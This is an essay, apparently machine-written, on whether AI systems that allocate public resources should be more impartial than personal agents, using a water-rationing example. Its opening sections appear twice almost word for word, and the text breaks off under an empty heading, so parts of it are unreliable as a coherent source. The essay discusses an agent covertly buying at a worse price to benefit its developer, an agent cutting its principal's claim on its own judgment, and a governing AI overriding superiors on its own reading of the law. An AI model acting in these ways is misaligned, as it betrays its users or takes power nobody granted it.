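# Should AI systems that govern be more impartial than personal AI agents?

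## Personal agents, governing systems and the meaning of impartiality

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now act for people and also make decisions about them. Some book hotels or negotiate prices for a single customer, while others rank applicants for housing, score bids for public contracts or control the flow of electricity to a city. Most people expect judges and officials to be more impartial than they would ever ask a parent, a friend or an advocate to be. Whether AI systems that govern should likewise be more impartial than those that serve one person depends a good deal on what impartiality means.

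Suppose a water authority uses an AI system to divide its supply of 900 units in a dry season. A hospital claims 300 units, a group of farms claims 600 and the district's households claim 500, for a total of 1,400. Each party has its own AI agent, which files the party's claim and argues for it. Assume for now that the claims are honest, since inflated claims are a separate problem.

### Three impartial ways to divide the water

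Economists call this a claims problem, in which several parties have claims on a resource and there is too little of it to honour them all. *Axiomatic and game-theoretic analysis of bankruptcy and taxation problems* (Thomson, 2014) surveys a large literature on such cases, much of it about the creditors of a bankrupt firm. Three rules from that literature are enough here.

The simplest rule gives every party the same fraction of its claim. A party with claim *c* receives *c* × *E*/*C*, where *E* is the supply and *C* is the sum of the claims. Here *E*/*C* is 900/1,400, or about 64 per cent, so the hospital gets 193 units, the farms 386 and the households 321.

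Another rule first meets the hospital's claim of 300 in full, then divides the other 600 units between farms and households in proportion to their claims, which gives the farms 327 and the households 273. Real bankruptcies follow similar rules. *Priority and Proportionality in Bankruptcy* points out that some groups of creditors are paid before others and that the members of each group share proportionally.

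The last rule makes awards as equal as possible without giving any party more than it claimed. Each party receives the smaller of its claim and a common level λ, which is set so that the awards add up to the water supply. Here λ is 300, so all three parties receive 300 units. With 1,000 units, the hospital would still receive 300, its full claim, and the other two would receive 350 each.

| Rule | Hospital (claims 300) | Farms (claim 600) | Households (claim 500) |
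|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional shares | 193 (64% of claim) | 386 (64%) | 321 (64%) |
| Hospital first, then proportional shares | 300 (100%) | 327 (55%) | 273 (55%) |
| Equal awards, capped at each claim | 300 (100%) | 300 (50%) | 300 (60%) |

All three rules are impartial in the sense that none favours the farmer whose cousin manages the reservoir. But the hospital's award varies by 107 units depending on the rule, and the farms' award by 86, so impartiality in this sense is not enough to determine which rule to use.

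Choosing between these rules requires some further idea of fairness. Bandyopadhyay, Ertemel and colleagues (2026), in *Integrating Proportionality and Egalitarianism in Claims Problems*, treat proportional shares as a merit-based ideal, which they trace to Aristotle, and capped equal awards as an egalitarian one. They also construct a range of compromises between the two, in which each party first gets a fixed minimum, capped at its claim, and the remainder is divided in proportion to unmet claims. With a minimum of 100 units, the water splits 209, 373 and 318. They also describe a rule at the opposite extreme from equal awards, which equalises losses as far as possible and is just as free of favouritism. In the water case, every party would go about 167 units short, leaving the hospital with only 133.

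Unlike the other two rules, hospital first has to be defended by something besides the size of the claims, presumably what happens to patients if the hospital runs out of water. Suppose the households had claimed 300, the same as the hospital. Proportional shares and capped equal awards would then give both the same amount, which satisfies "equal treatment of equals", a standard requirement in this literature that identical claims receive identical awards. Hospital first would still give the hospital 300 and the households only 200.

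### When a rule that names a hospital is still impartial

A rule that singles out a hospital does not seem impartial under an influential definition by the philosopher Bernard Gert, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Impartiality* (2002, revised September 2026) takes as its starting point. For Gert, an agent is impartial in some respect, toward some group, if and only if what the agent does in that respect is not influenced by which members of the group benefit or suffer. A system that puts the hospital first is influenced by who benefits.

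The philosopher Brad Hooker, in *When Is Impartiality Morally Appropriate?*, holds that applying a rule impartially means being guided only by the distinctions the rule itself marks as relevant. An employer who rewards productivity is impartial if bonuses depend on past output and not on personal liking, even though some workers get more. By the same reasoning, the water authority's AI applies "hospital first" impartially if it would put any hospital first, whoever ran it. It would fail if it interpreted "hospital" to include a board member's spa. Vague rules leave room for this kind of cheating. Hooker's example is a man who interprets "contribution" to reward strength over planning because he likes strong people.

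In this report, impartiality means giving no one's claim extra weight because of who they are or how they are connected to the decider. This definition fits the repair, where the hospital gets priority because of what the water is used for there.

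## Personal agents, governing systems and the meaning of impartiality

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now act for people and make decisions about them. Some book hotels or negotiate prices for a single customer. Others rank applicants for housing, score bids for public contracts or control the flow of electricity to a city. Most people expect judges and officials to be impartial in a way they would never expect of a parent, a friend or an advocate. Whether AI systems that govern should likewise be more impartial than those that serve one person depends a good deal on what impartiality is.

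Suppose a water authority uses an AI system to divide 900 units of water in a dry season. A hospital claims 300 units, a group of farms claims 600 and the district's households claim 500, for a total of 1,400. Each party has its own AI agent, which files the claim and argues for it. Assume for now that the claims are honest, since inflated claims are a separate problem.

### Three impartial ways to divide the water

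Economists call this a claims problem, where several parties have claims on a resource and there is too little of it to honour them all. *Axiomatic and game-theoretic analysis of bankruptcy and taxation problems* (Thomson, 2014) surveys the literature on such problems. Only three rules for dividing the resource are needed here.

The simplest rule gives every party the same fraction of its claim. Here the fraction is 900/1,400, or about 64 per cent, so the hospital gets 193 units, the farms 386 and the households 321. In general, a party with claim *c* receives *c* × *E*/*C*, where *E* is the supply and *C* is the sum of the claims.

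Another rule meets the hospital's claim of 300 in full, then divides the other 600 units between farms and households in proportion to their claims, which gives the farms 327 and the households 273. Real bankruptcies use similar rules. *Priority and Proportionality in Bankruptcy* points out that some groups of creditors are paid before others, and the members of each group share proportionally.

The last rule makes awards as equal as possible without giving any party more than it claimed. All three allotments rise together, each stopping when it reaches the party's claim, until the water runs out. Here, the water runs out when all three reach 300. With 1,000 units, the hospital would stop at its claim of 300 and the other two would each receive 350. Formally, each party receives the smaller of its claim and a common level λ, set so that the awards add up to the supply.

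| Rule | Hospital (claims 300) | Farms (claim 600) | Households (claim 500) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional shares | 193 (64% of claim) | 386 (64%) | 321 (64%) |
| Hospital first, then proportional shares | 300 (100%) | 327 (55%) | 273 (55%) |
| Equal awards, capped at each claim | 300 (100%) | 300 (50%) | 300 (60%) |

All three rules are impartial in the sense that none of them favours the farmer whose cousin manages the reservoir. But the hospital's award varies by up to 107 units depending on the rule, and the farms' award by up to 86, so impartiality alone does not determine which rule to use.

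Some further idea of fairness has to do that. Bandyopadhyay, Ertemel and colleagues (2026), in *Integrating Proportionality and Egalitarianism in Claims Problems*, read proportional shares as a merit-based ideal, which they trace to Aristotle, and capped equal awards as an egalitarian one. They also construct a range of compromises, in which each party first gets a fixed minimum, capped at its claim, and the rest is divided in proportion to their unmet claims. With a minimum of 100 units, the water splits 209, 373 and 318. At the other extreme, they describe a rule that also favours no party but equalises losses instead of awards as far as possible. In the water case, every party would go about 167 units short, leaving the hospital with only 133.

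The hospital-first rule needs a different kind of defence from the other two rules. Suppose the households had claimed 300, the same as the hospital. Proportional shares and capped equal awards would then give both the same amount, satisfying "equal treatment of equals", a standard requirement in this literature that identical claims receive identical awards. The hospital-first rule would still give the hospital 300 and the households only 200. Its defenders have to justify the difference by something other than the size of the claims, presumably what happens to patients when the hospital runs out of water.

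### When a rule that singles out a hospital is still impartial

It is hard to see how such a rule could count as impartial under one influential definition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Impartiality* (2002, revised September 2026) begins with the philosopher Bernard Gert's account, in which an agent is impartial in some respect toward a group if and only if which members benefit or suffer has no influence on what the agent does in that respect. A system that puts the hospital first is plainly influenced by who benefits.

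The philosopher Brad Hooker argues in *When Is Impartiality Morally Appropriate?* that applying a rule impartially means letting only the distinctions the rule marks as relevant guide the decision. An employer who rewards productivity is impartial if bonuses depend on past output rather than personal liking, even though some workers get more. By the same reasoning, the water authority's AI applies "hospital first" impartially if it would put any hospital first, whoever ran it. It would not be impartial if it stretched "hospital" to cover a board member's spa. Vague rules leave room for this kind of stretching, as in Hooker's example of a man who interprets "contribution" to reward strength over planning because he likes strong people.

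Impartiality can be defined as giving no one's claim extra weight because of who they are or how they are connected to the decider. A hospital can still get priority for water under this definition, because the priority is based on what the water is used for there.

A procedure can be impartial by this definition and still be wrong. If the authority had promised the hospital its full supply, drawing lots among the three parties would favour nobody but would break the promise. Impartiality is also always among a particular group. The authority's AI could treat its three claimants impartially while ignoring a town downstream that has no agent and has filed no claim. The economist Amartya Sen, whose work the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses, calls this "closed" impartiality and contrasts it with an "open" kind that considers the viewpoints of outsiders.

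### Personal, governing and infrastructural AI

The agents that represent the hospital, the farms and the households are personal agents, meaning AI systems that each act for one user, for example by searching, buying or negotiating. The person or body an agent acts for is its principal. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues, 2024), a study written mostly by researchers at Google, similarly defines an "AI assistant" as a system whose function is to plan and carry out actions on a user's behalf, in line with the user's expectations.

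Personal agents and governing systems are defined by function rather than ability, just as a sales assistant is someone who is supposed to recommend products, whether or not they do it well. The same AI model could argue for the farms in a water dispute one day and divide the water the next. Applying different rules to these two jobs requires a role-specific standard, which is a norm that applies to a system because of the job it does. Judges, for example, have a duty to step aside from a relative's case because of their role.

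The agents in this example serve groups, so the term "one user" applies only loosely. Gabriel and colleagues distinguish personal assistants from semi-personal ones, which serve a small and well-defined group such as a family, and from impersonal ones, which help anyone who meets some condition, such as every customer with a complaint. The farms' agent looks semi-personal, but the households' agent represents a whole district, including people who disagree about garden hoses. The example treats each group as a single principal with a single claim, which hides those disagreements.

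The authority's system is a governing AI, meaning one that makes or shapes binding decisions about people who did not choose it. These decisions include awards, permits, rankings and allocations. A risk score that a judge reads before setting bail can count, because it may shape the decision even though the judge signs the order. In September 2025 Albania's government went further, at least in name, when it announced an AI agent as its minister for public procurement and presented the move as part of its fight against corruption (*A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, 2025).

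Such systems all have power over people. The philosopher Seth Lazar describes power as, roughly, the ability to shape other people's prospects, options, beliefs and desires. Lazar (2024), in *Lecture I*, gives the example of a virtual world run by Meta, where the software prevents users from groping one another's avatars by making it impossible to enter another avatar's personal space, rather than by telling them not to. Lazar adds that when people speak of an algorithm exercising power, they usually mean that whoever designed or deployed it exercises power through it. In the water case, then, the authority governs through the AI, and a complaint about the allocation is ultimately a complaint against the authority.

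Infrastructural AI runs a service that many people depend on and cannot easily leave, such as a power grid, a water supply or a dominant platform. The category only partly overlaps with governing AI. Software that only keeps water pressure steady is infrastructural, but it governs very little until a shortage forces a choice about whose pressure will drop. The operator does not have to be a state. The legal scholar Gilad Abiri argues that search engines and social media companies already govern in this way, by ranking speech and determining what people are likely to find out. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (Abiri, 2026) repeats an earlier description of such platforms as "too public to be fully private".

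These systems differ from personal agents in three ways, all of them matters of degree. The first is consent. The hospital chose its agent, but no one in the district chose the authority's AI. The second is the ability to leave. The farms can dismiss an agent that serves them badly, but a household cannot switch to a different water main. The third is the number of people bound. An error by the hospital's agent affects mostly the hospital, while an error in the allocation affects everyone at once. A personal agent also affects outsiders, as when it drives a hard bargain with a shopkeeper, but the shopkeeper can usually refuse the deal.

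### Neutrality, loyalty and legitimacy

Three other words often stand in for impartiality, and each means something else.

Neutrality means not taking sides between contested political or moral views. The liberal philosopher John Rawls wanted the state to be neutral in roughly this sense, leaving each person free to hold their own idea of a good life. An AI system can be impartial without being neutral, and vice versa. Suppose the authority gave organic farms extra water because it considered organic farming morally superior. If its AI applied that rule the same way to every farm, it would be applying a non-neutral policy impartially. An official who has no opinion about farming but favours a farmer in return for a bribe is neutral but not impartial.

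Loyalty means putting the principal's interests first, within stated limits, and avoiding or disclosing conflicts of interest. It is a form of partiality that many people consider a virtue. The farms' agent is doing what the farms want when it presses for 600 units and leaves the hospital to make its own case. It would be disloyal if it quietly softened the claim because its developer also had a contract with the hospital.

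Power over people is legitimate when it is justified, or when they accept it as justified, and writers on AI use the word in both senses. Abiri means acceptance, a widespread belief among those subject to power that it is exercised rightfully. Lazar means justification itself, which for governing power requires justified ends, legitimate procedures and an authorised person or body exercising it. A district might accept a water allocation that secretly favours the reservoir manager's cousin, or reject a flawless one because nobody asked the residents whether an AI should divide their water. Abiri thinks social media companies faced a version of the second problem, since the public questioned what right a few firms had to set the rules for speech even though their services gave people far more reach.

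### How impartial rules make room for partial agents

In the water case, it seems right for the authority's AI to favour no one and also right for the farms' agent to favour the farms. These judgements appear to contradict each other. In *Justice as Impartiality* (1995), the British philosopher Brian Barry offered a way to accept both by distinguishing two levels at which people can be impartial.

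First-order impartiality concerns conduct. A person who practised it everywhere would give a stranger's child the same weight as their own. Second-order impartiality concerns the choice of rules, which may allow people to favour their own side. Sládeček (2016) explains in *Second-order Impartiality and Public Sphere* that Barry believed much of the quarrel over impartiality came from confusing the two levels. A single set of rules that everyone has reason to accept can allow parents to put their own children first but forbid a parent who judges a competition from favouring their child in it. Barry objected to theories that demand first-order impartiality all the time because they apply to the whole of life a standard that common sense keeps for "judges and bureaucrats acting in their official capacities".

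Barry borrowed a device for testing rules from the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, which Cross (2001) explains in *A Theory of Impartial Justice*. In this thought experiment, people meet to agree on the rules of their society. They know who they are and what they want, unlike the parties in Rawls's better-known version, who choose without knowing their own place in society. They also want principles that others with the same motive could accept. A rule passes only if no one could reasonably reject it. This protects small groups, since a rule that benefits 95 per cent of people at the expense of the other 5 per cent can still fail.

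Under this test, the farms could reasonably reject a rule that forbids their agent to argue for them, because it takes away their say in their own affairs. The hospital and the households could reject such a rule for their own agents. A rule that lets everyone have an advocate does better, because each party gets the freedom it grants the others. If a rule let the authority's AI add 50 units for whichever party has friends on the board, the parties without friends there would reject it. The test therefore permits partial agents but not a partial allocator. It also limits the agents, which may argue for their side but may not, for example, tamper with the water meters.

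Barry's standard requires more than applying rules impartially. Hooker imagines a man who campaigns for a code of rules because it will benefit his own group, then applies it without favouritism. A water board full of farmers could do the same by adopting proportional shares, the one of the three rules that is best for farms, and having an AI apply it exactly. An audit of the AI's arithmetic would find no errors. It therefore matters a great deal whether a governing AI only applies a rule or also helps choose it.

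Barry's test is weakest in its use of the word "reasonably". Richard Arneson complained that the test amounts to telling people to follow whichever moral rules have the best moral reasons behind them. Cross replies that the parties have already accepted one another as equals and stopped insisting on their own idea of the good life, which leaves much less to argue about. That reply only partly resolves the water case, where it would be odd to call either party unreasonable. The hospital has a serious objection to proportional shares if the missing 107 units would close a ward. The farms can object just as seriously to capped equal awards, which meet half their claim while the hospital gets everything it asked for.

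Barry's theory allows for disagreements of this kind. It requires a society's constitution to be neutral but leaves many ordinary political questions to argument and voting. Under this theory, an elected council could choose any of the three rules without violating impartiality. Arneson worried that a majority would use the same freedom to impose its values on everyone else.

The debate about AI has four competing positions. The first is that a governing AI owes the people under it stricter impartiality than a personal agent owes outsiders, much as public officials answer to stricter norms than private citizens do. The second, held by defenders of loyal agents, is that a personal agent should take its user's side within limits. The third is that every AI system should have the same core values, and only its tasks should vary with its role. The fourth is to rely as little as possible on any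 AI's values and to divide power so that different bodies make, apply and review the rules, as separation-of-powers theory does for governments.

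## The case for stricter impartiality in governing roles

People who must live with a decision, and had no say in who makes it, can fairly expect more of the decider than competence. Defenders of stricter duties for governing AI start from that thought. Applied to the water authority, their argument has five steps:

1. The authority's AI binds the hospital, the farms and the households, none of which chose it and none of which can get water elsewhere.
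2. Whoever holds power of this kind must be able to justify it to each person under it.
3. Favour that the authority cannot explain to the losing side defeats that justification.
4. A personal agent has no such power over outsiders, who usually know whose side it is on.
5. A governing AI therefore has to be more impartial than a personal agent.

The words "each person" recall the test Barry borrowed from Scanlon, under which a rule fails if anyone could reasonably reject it. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) leans towards a similar test for the standards that AI systems follow.

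The demand for justification is stronger where people cannot leave. A household cannot refuse its water allocation, so its main protection is being given a justification for it. Private companies can put people in a similar position. *Governing Well in the Algorithmic Age* (2026) points out that platforms give their users a contract but "no membership, mandate, or representation".

An authority that doesn't explain its decisions can lose legitimacy even when nobody is corrupt. Suppose the farms get 30 extra units because of a broken pump, but the authority never mentions the pump. The allocation may be justified, yet the hospital cannot tell it apart from a favour to the reservoir manager's cousin. Abiri cites the psychologist Tom Tyler, who found that people accept even unwelcome decisions more readily when authorities give reasons they can follow. Abiri therefore considers opacity a flaw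 in a system's legitimacy even when its decisions are accurate.

### What judges and civil servants owe

The argument draws mostly on ideas about public office. The classic description of the impersonal official comes from the German sociologist Max Weber. *Weberian Bureaucracy* (Sager and Rosser, 2021) summarises his model of bureaucracy as a trained, rule-bound and impersonal body of public servants under a clear hierarchy. The model is an "ideal type", a deliberate simplification that real offices only approximate.

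In his essay *Bureaucracy*, Weber wrote that modern officials work *sine ira et studio*, without anger or fondness, and "without regard for persons". He contrasted them with the lords of older societies, who ruled through personal sympathy, favour and gratitude. The modern official does not own the post or live off its proceeds, keeps public and private money separate, and leaves written files that a higher office can review on appeal.

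The March 2015 version of the UK Government's *Civil Service code* turns a similar ideal into duties for civil servants. It defines impartiality as "acting solely according to the merits of the case" and serving governments of different parties equally well. It also forbids them to act in a way that "unjustifiably favours or discriminates against particular individuals or interests". The word "unjustifiably" allows a rule like putting the hospital first, which favours an interest for a reason anyone can inspect.

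Courts also follow an old maxim that no one may judge their own cause. A judge with a connection to a case recuses themselves, and another judge hears it. The House of Lords applied the maxim strictly in the 1852 English case *Dimes v Grand Junction Canal*. The Lord Chancellor, Lord Cottenham, had upheld rulings in favour of a canal company in which he owned shares. The Lords set his decision aside, even though they said nobody could suppose the shares had influenced him.

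Lord Cottenham's case shows that the duty to have no stake in the outcome is separate from the duty not to favour a party, since he had a stake but no one believed he favoured either side. The duty to give reasons is a third duty. A water authority could breach any one of the three and still respect the other two.

| Duty | Norm in public office | A breach of this duty alone |
|---|---|---|
| No favour to a party | The code's ban on unjustified favour | The AI openly adds 5 per cent to every farm's award because the board admires farmers |
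| No stake in the outcome | Recusal, and limits on gifts | The AI follows the rule and publishes its working, but its supplier earns a fee on each unit the farms receive |
| Reasons the public can examine | Written files and appeals | The AI follows the rule and nobody profits, but the authority publishes only the totals |

These duties call for different checks. An auditor can test for favour by swapping the names on two claims and seeing whether the awards change. Checking for stakes mostly means examining contracts and ownership, because an AI system owns no shares but its developer may well have customers among the claimants. The supplier's fee would still be a stake even if an audit found no favour in the awards, just as Lord Cottenham's stake invalidated his ruling despite his good character.

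Reasons are the hardest of the three for AI. Weber held that every official act either applies a rule or weighs ends against means, and has "rationally debatable" reasons behind it. The inner workings of a large model can seldom be debated in that way. Abiri accepts that an authority cannot always explain each output and suggests substitutes: stable published principles on what the system will and will not do, short letters in plain language for serious decisions, and a way to contest the result. The published principles are the weakest substitute, because the hospital can learn from them which rule the authority adopted but not whether the AI followed it in the hospital's case.

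A personal agent has duties similar to two of these. The farms' agent should have no hidden interest that conflicts with theirs, and it should be able to tell them why it settled for less than 600 units. But it owes that explanation only to the farms, and it may favour them. The governing role is stricter because the system must explain its decisions to the public and may not favour one party.

### How the idea appears in research on AI

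AI alignment research aims to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. In *Aligned with Whom?*, Korinek and Balwit (2022) object that much of this research leaves unclear whose goals those are. They call a system directly aligned if it pursues its operator's goals, regardless of the effects on anyone else. A socially aligned system pursues goals consistent with society's and takes into account the welfare of everyone it affects. Direct and social alignment differ when a system creates externalities, which are effects on people who neither agreed to them nor were compensated. One of their examples is a recommendation system that keeps users engaged, as its operator wants, but polarises the public.

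An AI system can be socially aligned without treating everyone alike. Korinek and Balwit describe two corporations whose AI systems compete for customers. Each harms the other, but society permits such competition, so both systems can count as socially aligned. The farms' agent could also count as socially aligned while arguing only for the farms, but the job of the authority's AI is to weigh the interests of all the claimants.

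Society often has no settled goal for such a system to pursue, so Korinek and Balwit ask AI systems to respect only a partial ordering, meaning the comparisons between options on which people generally agree. Such agreement may settle little, as the water case shows. If each party cares only about its own award, all three agree that letting 100 units leak away is worse than sharing them out, but they do not agree on how to rank any two of the three rules. A vote would choose proportional shares over either rival by two to one, because the farms and the households both do best under that rule, but it is the worst of the three for the hospital.

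Korinek and Balwit accept near-universal agreement as a looser standard, and it might still resolve the conflict if a shortage at the hospital would kill people. Otherwise they leave the conflict to governance, which here means the council. A governing AI that picked a rule itself would be making a decision that nobody had assigned to it.

Korinek and Balwit also want society to impose some norms on AI systems directly, instead of relying on their operators to behave well. They observe that it is easier to establish whether an algorithm's lending decisions are unbiased than it was when individual loan officers made them. This supports the case for stricter duties, because a standard may be easier to enforce on a governing AI than on a hundred officials.

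Zhi-Xuan and colleagues make the clearest case that an AI system's standards should depend on its job. They argue against treating human preferences as the target of alignment and propose "normative standards appropriate to their social roles". They think developers already do something like this, since the people who rate a chatbot's answers during training mostly judge whether an answer is helpful or harmless, which measures how well the chatbot does its job rather than what the raters personally want. A general assistant would be held to the standard of a good assistant, who respects the user's values and might refuse to harm others directly. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues add that the standards for AI systems that exercise power over people should be legitimate as well as fair. They do not work out what a governing system's standards would contain, and the three duties from public office are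 one way to fill that gap.

Their paper also guards against a much more ambitious reading of impartiality. A system could try to maximise the welfare of everyone at once, by choosing the outcome *x* with the highest value of

*U*(*x*) = *w*₁*U*₁(*x*) + *w*₂*U*₂(*x*) + … + *w*ₙ*U*ₙ(*x*)

where *U*₁(*x*) measures how good the outcome is for the first person, and so on, and the weights *w* are all equal. The economist John Harsanyi proved that a decision-maker must use a weighted sum of this form if everyone involved meets certain conditions of rationality and the decision-maker respects every unanimous preference. Equal weights favour nobody, so the formula looks like impartiality in its purest form.

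Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reject maximizing everyone's combined welfare as a goal for AI. They doubt that gains to different people can always be compared on one scale, and they think the calculation is intractable for a whole society. They also expect that a developer who tried to build such a planner would concentrate immense power and end up imposing its own values. Korinek and Balwit similarly argue that a perfect altruist who runs an AI for society's benefit becomes a dictator if they misjudge what society wants. Stricter impartiality is therefore easier to defend as a limit on how a system does a job that others have defined than as a mission to improve the world on everyone's behalf.

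Schmitz and Bryson (2025), in *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies*, apply the norms of public office to AI most directly. They worry about what they call an ethics sink, where responsibility disappears because everyone treats the AI as the decision-maker. They set three conditions for using AI in a public body. Clear and just lines of accountability must run to human beings, those people must be able to verify that the system works correctly, and the system must not impair either of a bureaucracy's two purposes. These are carrying out legislation faithfully and stewardship, which means keeping the state stable and capable over the long run.

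Schmitz and Bryson insist on human accountability because bureaucracies rely on penalties. An official can lose a promotion, a job or their liberty, and cares about all of these. But an operator can edit or delete whatever part of an AI system responds to penalties. They would have AI serve as the "muscles, sinews, and ligaments" of an organisation, with people deciding its direction. On this view, the duty of impartiality belongs to the authority and its staff, and "the AI must be impartial" means that they must build or buy impartial systems and check them.

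People can verify an AI system's work without reading the model's internals. If the system lists the points on which two documents disagree, a clerk can check the list against the documents. Verification becomes harder as the number of decisions grows. An engineer who signs thousands of allocations a day has verified very little, and may become what the researcher Madeleine Elish calls a "moral crumple zone", a person who takes the blame for a system they could not control.

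### Partisan programmes, unjust rules and mercy

Elections exist partly so that one side's programme can win. If a district elects a council that promised to protect farming, an AI that removed every advantage for farmers would overrule the voters. Critics can therefore argue that strict impartiality does not belong in democratic government.

British law gives partisan and impartial roles to different people. Under the *Constitutional Reform and Governance Act 2010*, the civil service code must require officials to serve the government of the day "whatever its political complexion", while ministers remain free to pursue their party's programme. The code also exempts special advisers, who are political appointees, from its requirements of objectivity and impartiality. By analogy, the council may adopt proportional shares of the water because it wants to help farmers, but the AI should then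 apply them to every claimant, including farmers who voted for the other side. An AI that drafts policy for the ruling party, and does not also divide the water, can be as partisan as a special adviser because it does the same job.

This reply works well when the council states a rule, but badly when the council tells the AI to "support farming where reasonable", because the AI then makes policy with every award. The council can fix this by writing a more precise rule, though politicians may not want to if vagueness lets them avoid blame.

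Another objection is that applying a bad rule evenly does not make it just. Weber himself saw that equality before the law does little for people without property, who may want government to even out their chances in life. He also observed that an impersonal bureaucracy will work for anyone who gains control of it. An occupying army, for example, needs to replace only the top officials, and the rest carry on.

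Defenders of stricter impartiality can concede that applying rules impartially is not enough, which is why Barry's test applies to the rules themselves. They can add that favouritism is a poor way to fix an unjust rule. An official who quietly bends the rule for people they happen to notice or like leaves it in place for everyone else. If officials publish their reasons instead, the public can at least see what the rule does.

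But AI may make the problem worse. Human officials can question instructions, leak them or resign, and a government with a cruel policy needs many of them to cooperate. Schmitz and Bryson warn that AI could weaken this resistance and give a malicious government more control over its own staff. They suggest testing in advance whether a hostile new government could quickly turn a system against the public. This is a serious drawback of replacing officials with software that applies any rule it receives, and impartiality does not reduce it.

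Good officials also make exceptions. A clerk who sees that a family missed a deadline because of a funeral may accept the form anyway, and few people would call the clerk corrupt. Much of this discretion is compatible with impartiality. If the authority's AI grants extra water to a household with a dialysis machine, it is still impartial as long as it would do the same for any household with the same need. Weber similarly held that officials with creative freedom still act for objective purposes and not from personal favour.

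AI threatens the variety of people who exercise discretion. The political theorist Bernardo Zacka argues that officials with different moral outlooks correct and complement one another, so an office with a strict clerk and a lenient one works better than an office with two of either. Schmitz and Bryson take up this argument and add that automation tends to move discretion from many front-line staff to a few system designers. If one model handles every case, its blind spots affect all of them. A family that meets an unsympathetic clerk can hope for a different one next time, but the same model is likely to give the same answer.

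Pure mercy is harder to accommodate. An official who forgives a debt out of compassion, and would not claim that everyone in the same position should be forgiven, is granting the kind of personal grace that Weber's bureaucracy replaced. A public body can still allow some mercy by leaving it to a named person. The water authority could have its AI divide 880 units by proportional shares and let an officer award the last 20 to hard cases. Holding back those 20 would reduce the hospital's share by about 4 units, the farms' by 9 and the households' by 7. The officer might still play favourites, but only with those 20 units and under their own name.

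### Loyalty to the law, the office or the office-holder

Impartiality between the claimants does not settle whose orders a governing AI should follow. Suppose the authority's chair tells the AI to withhold 40 units from the households without giving a reason.

Weber thought that a modern official owes loyalty to the purpose of the office, unlike a vassal, who is faithful to a person. In his lecture *Politics as a Vocation*, he described obedience under the rule of law as carrying out duties set by statute. He also said in the lecture that administrative staff obey those in power partly because of salaries and social honour. An AI has neither, so its design and the people who oversee it have to hold it to the purpose of its office.

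Under Britain's Civil Service Code, civil servants answer to ministers, but they must also comply with the law and be able to serve the next government as well as this one. The Institute for Government, a British think tank, explains that only an act of parliament can change the code's minimum requirements, which include impartiality, though a government can add further requirements without a vote. A minister can therefore direct officials but cannot release them from the duty to be impartial. A governing AI would need similar protection, because if the person in charge could rewrite the instruction that forbids favour, the AI's impartiality would depend on that person's own.

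An AI loyal only to the office-holder would obey whoever holds the password. Making it loyal only to the law is also dangerous, though less obviously, because laws are often vague. A system that overrode its superiors whenever it read a statute differently would hold a power that no voter or legislature had granted. The purpose of an office is even vaguer than the law, and an AI could persuade itself that it understood a water authority's purpose better than the board did.

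The most defensible answer combines them. The AI should follow the office-holder's instructions because the law gives the office authority, and only within the limits of that authority. If the chair changes the allocation rule by a published resolution that the law allows, the AI should apply the new rule even if the households do worse. If the chair privately asks for 40 units, the AI should decline, record the request and refer it to someone with the authority to rule on it. Under the code, human officials can similarly take a concern to a manager, then a nominated officer and then the Civil Service Commission, and they must resign if they still cannot carry out the instruction.

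Declining can also do harm, for example if the chair wants the 40 units to fight a fire and there is no time for a referral. The authority can plan for that by giving the chair a limited emergency power and requiring a published explanation within days of its use.

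## The case for personal agents that take their user's side

These duties all allow the farms' agent to favour the farms, and defenders of loyal agents think it would fail them if it did anything else. Suppose the agent decides that the hospital needs water more, and claims 500 units instead of the 600 the farms need. If water is shared in proportion to claims, the farms' award drops from 386 units to 346. The households gain 25 of those units and the hospital only 15, because the households' claim is larger. The other two agents have not reduced their own claims, and the authority's AI is now working from a wrong figure.

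In practice, an agent that also serves somebody else is probably a greater risk to users than an over-scrupulous one. In *AI Agents and the Law*, Riedl and Desai (2025) imagine a user who wants an item for less than $500. The agent finds it at one seller for $425 and at another for $450, and buys it for $450 because the company behind the agent has a deal with that seller. The user has stayed within budget and may never learn about the lower price.

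### What a loyal AI system has to do

*AI loyalty* (Aguirre, Dempsey and colleagues, 2020) sets out what loyalty would require of an AI system. It bases this on the role of a fiduciary, such as a doctor or lawyer, who has a duty to put a client's interests first. The paper suggests that an AI system could be more loyal than a human fiduciary, since it presumably has no salary or pride to protect. But the company that runs the system has its own interests, and most of the paper's criteria are in effect constraints on the company.

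Designers should remove clear conflicts of interest, such as recommendations that earn the developer money, and the system should prominently warn users about any that remain. Users or auditors should be able to inspect the system's goals, and ideally users could adjust its trade-offs, such as price against privacy. Aguirre and colleagues also want a loyal system to explain its decisions, keep track of who has rights over the data it uses, and tell users when an action puts their privacy at risk.

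Aguirre and colleagues don't think disclosure is enough by itself. Companies would put the notice in terms of use that nobody reads. If the law forbade that, people would see so many notices that they would ignore them all. Aguirre and colleagues would rather change how developers earn money. A developer that charges a subscription, or includes the assistant in the price of a phone, earns the same whichever hotel the assistant books. They acknowledge that loyal assistants might then go mostly to people who can afford them.

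A legal duty of loyalty would also be hard to write, because a user's "best interest" is hard to measure and one person's interests can conflict. Lawmakers could start by banning plain disloyalty, such as taking kickbacks, because a kickback is much easier to recognise than a failure to serve the user as well as possible.

### What the law of agency adds

Human agents already owe a legal duty of loyalty. Under the law of agency, which covers people who act on behalf of others, everything an agent does in that role must be for the principal's benefit. Riedl and Desai give the example of an agent whose principal sends them to buy 100 widgets for $10,000. If the agent finds the widgets for $9,000, they may not bill the principal $10,000 and keep the difference. The principal doesn't have to forbid this in advance. The duty exists because nobody can list every way an agent might cheat.

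Riedl and Desai argue that AI training leaves a gap here. Developers mostly train models to be helpful, honest and harmless, and an agent that paid $450 could arguably meet all three standards. It completed the task within budget, it need not have told the user anything false, and it did nothing dangerous or offensive.

The law of agency also protects the people an agent deals with. A seller may want to know whom an agent represents, to decide whether to do business with them and to know who is liable if the deal goes wrong. Riedl and Desai want AI shopping agents to disclose this too. This doesn't have to conflict with loyalty, because the farms' agent can name the farms without revealing the smallest award they would accept.

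The law's penalties are harder to apply to AI. A human agent who is authorized to spend only $100 but spends $150 may have to cover the extra $50. Software has no money, so the user, the developer or the seller has to bear the loss.

### Agents that answer to a platform

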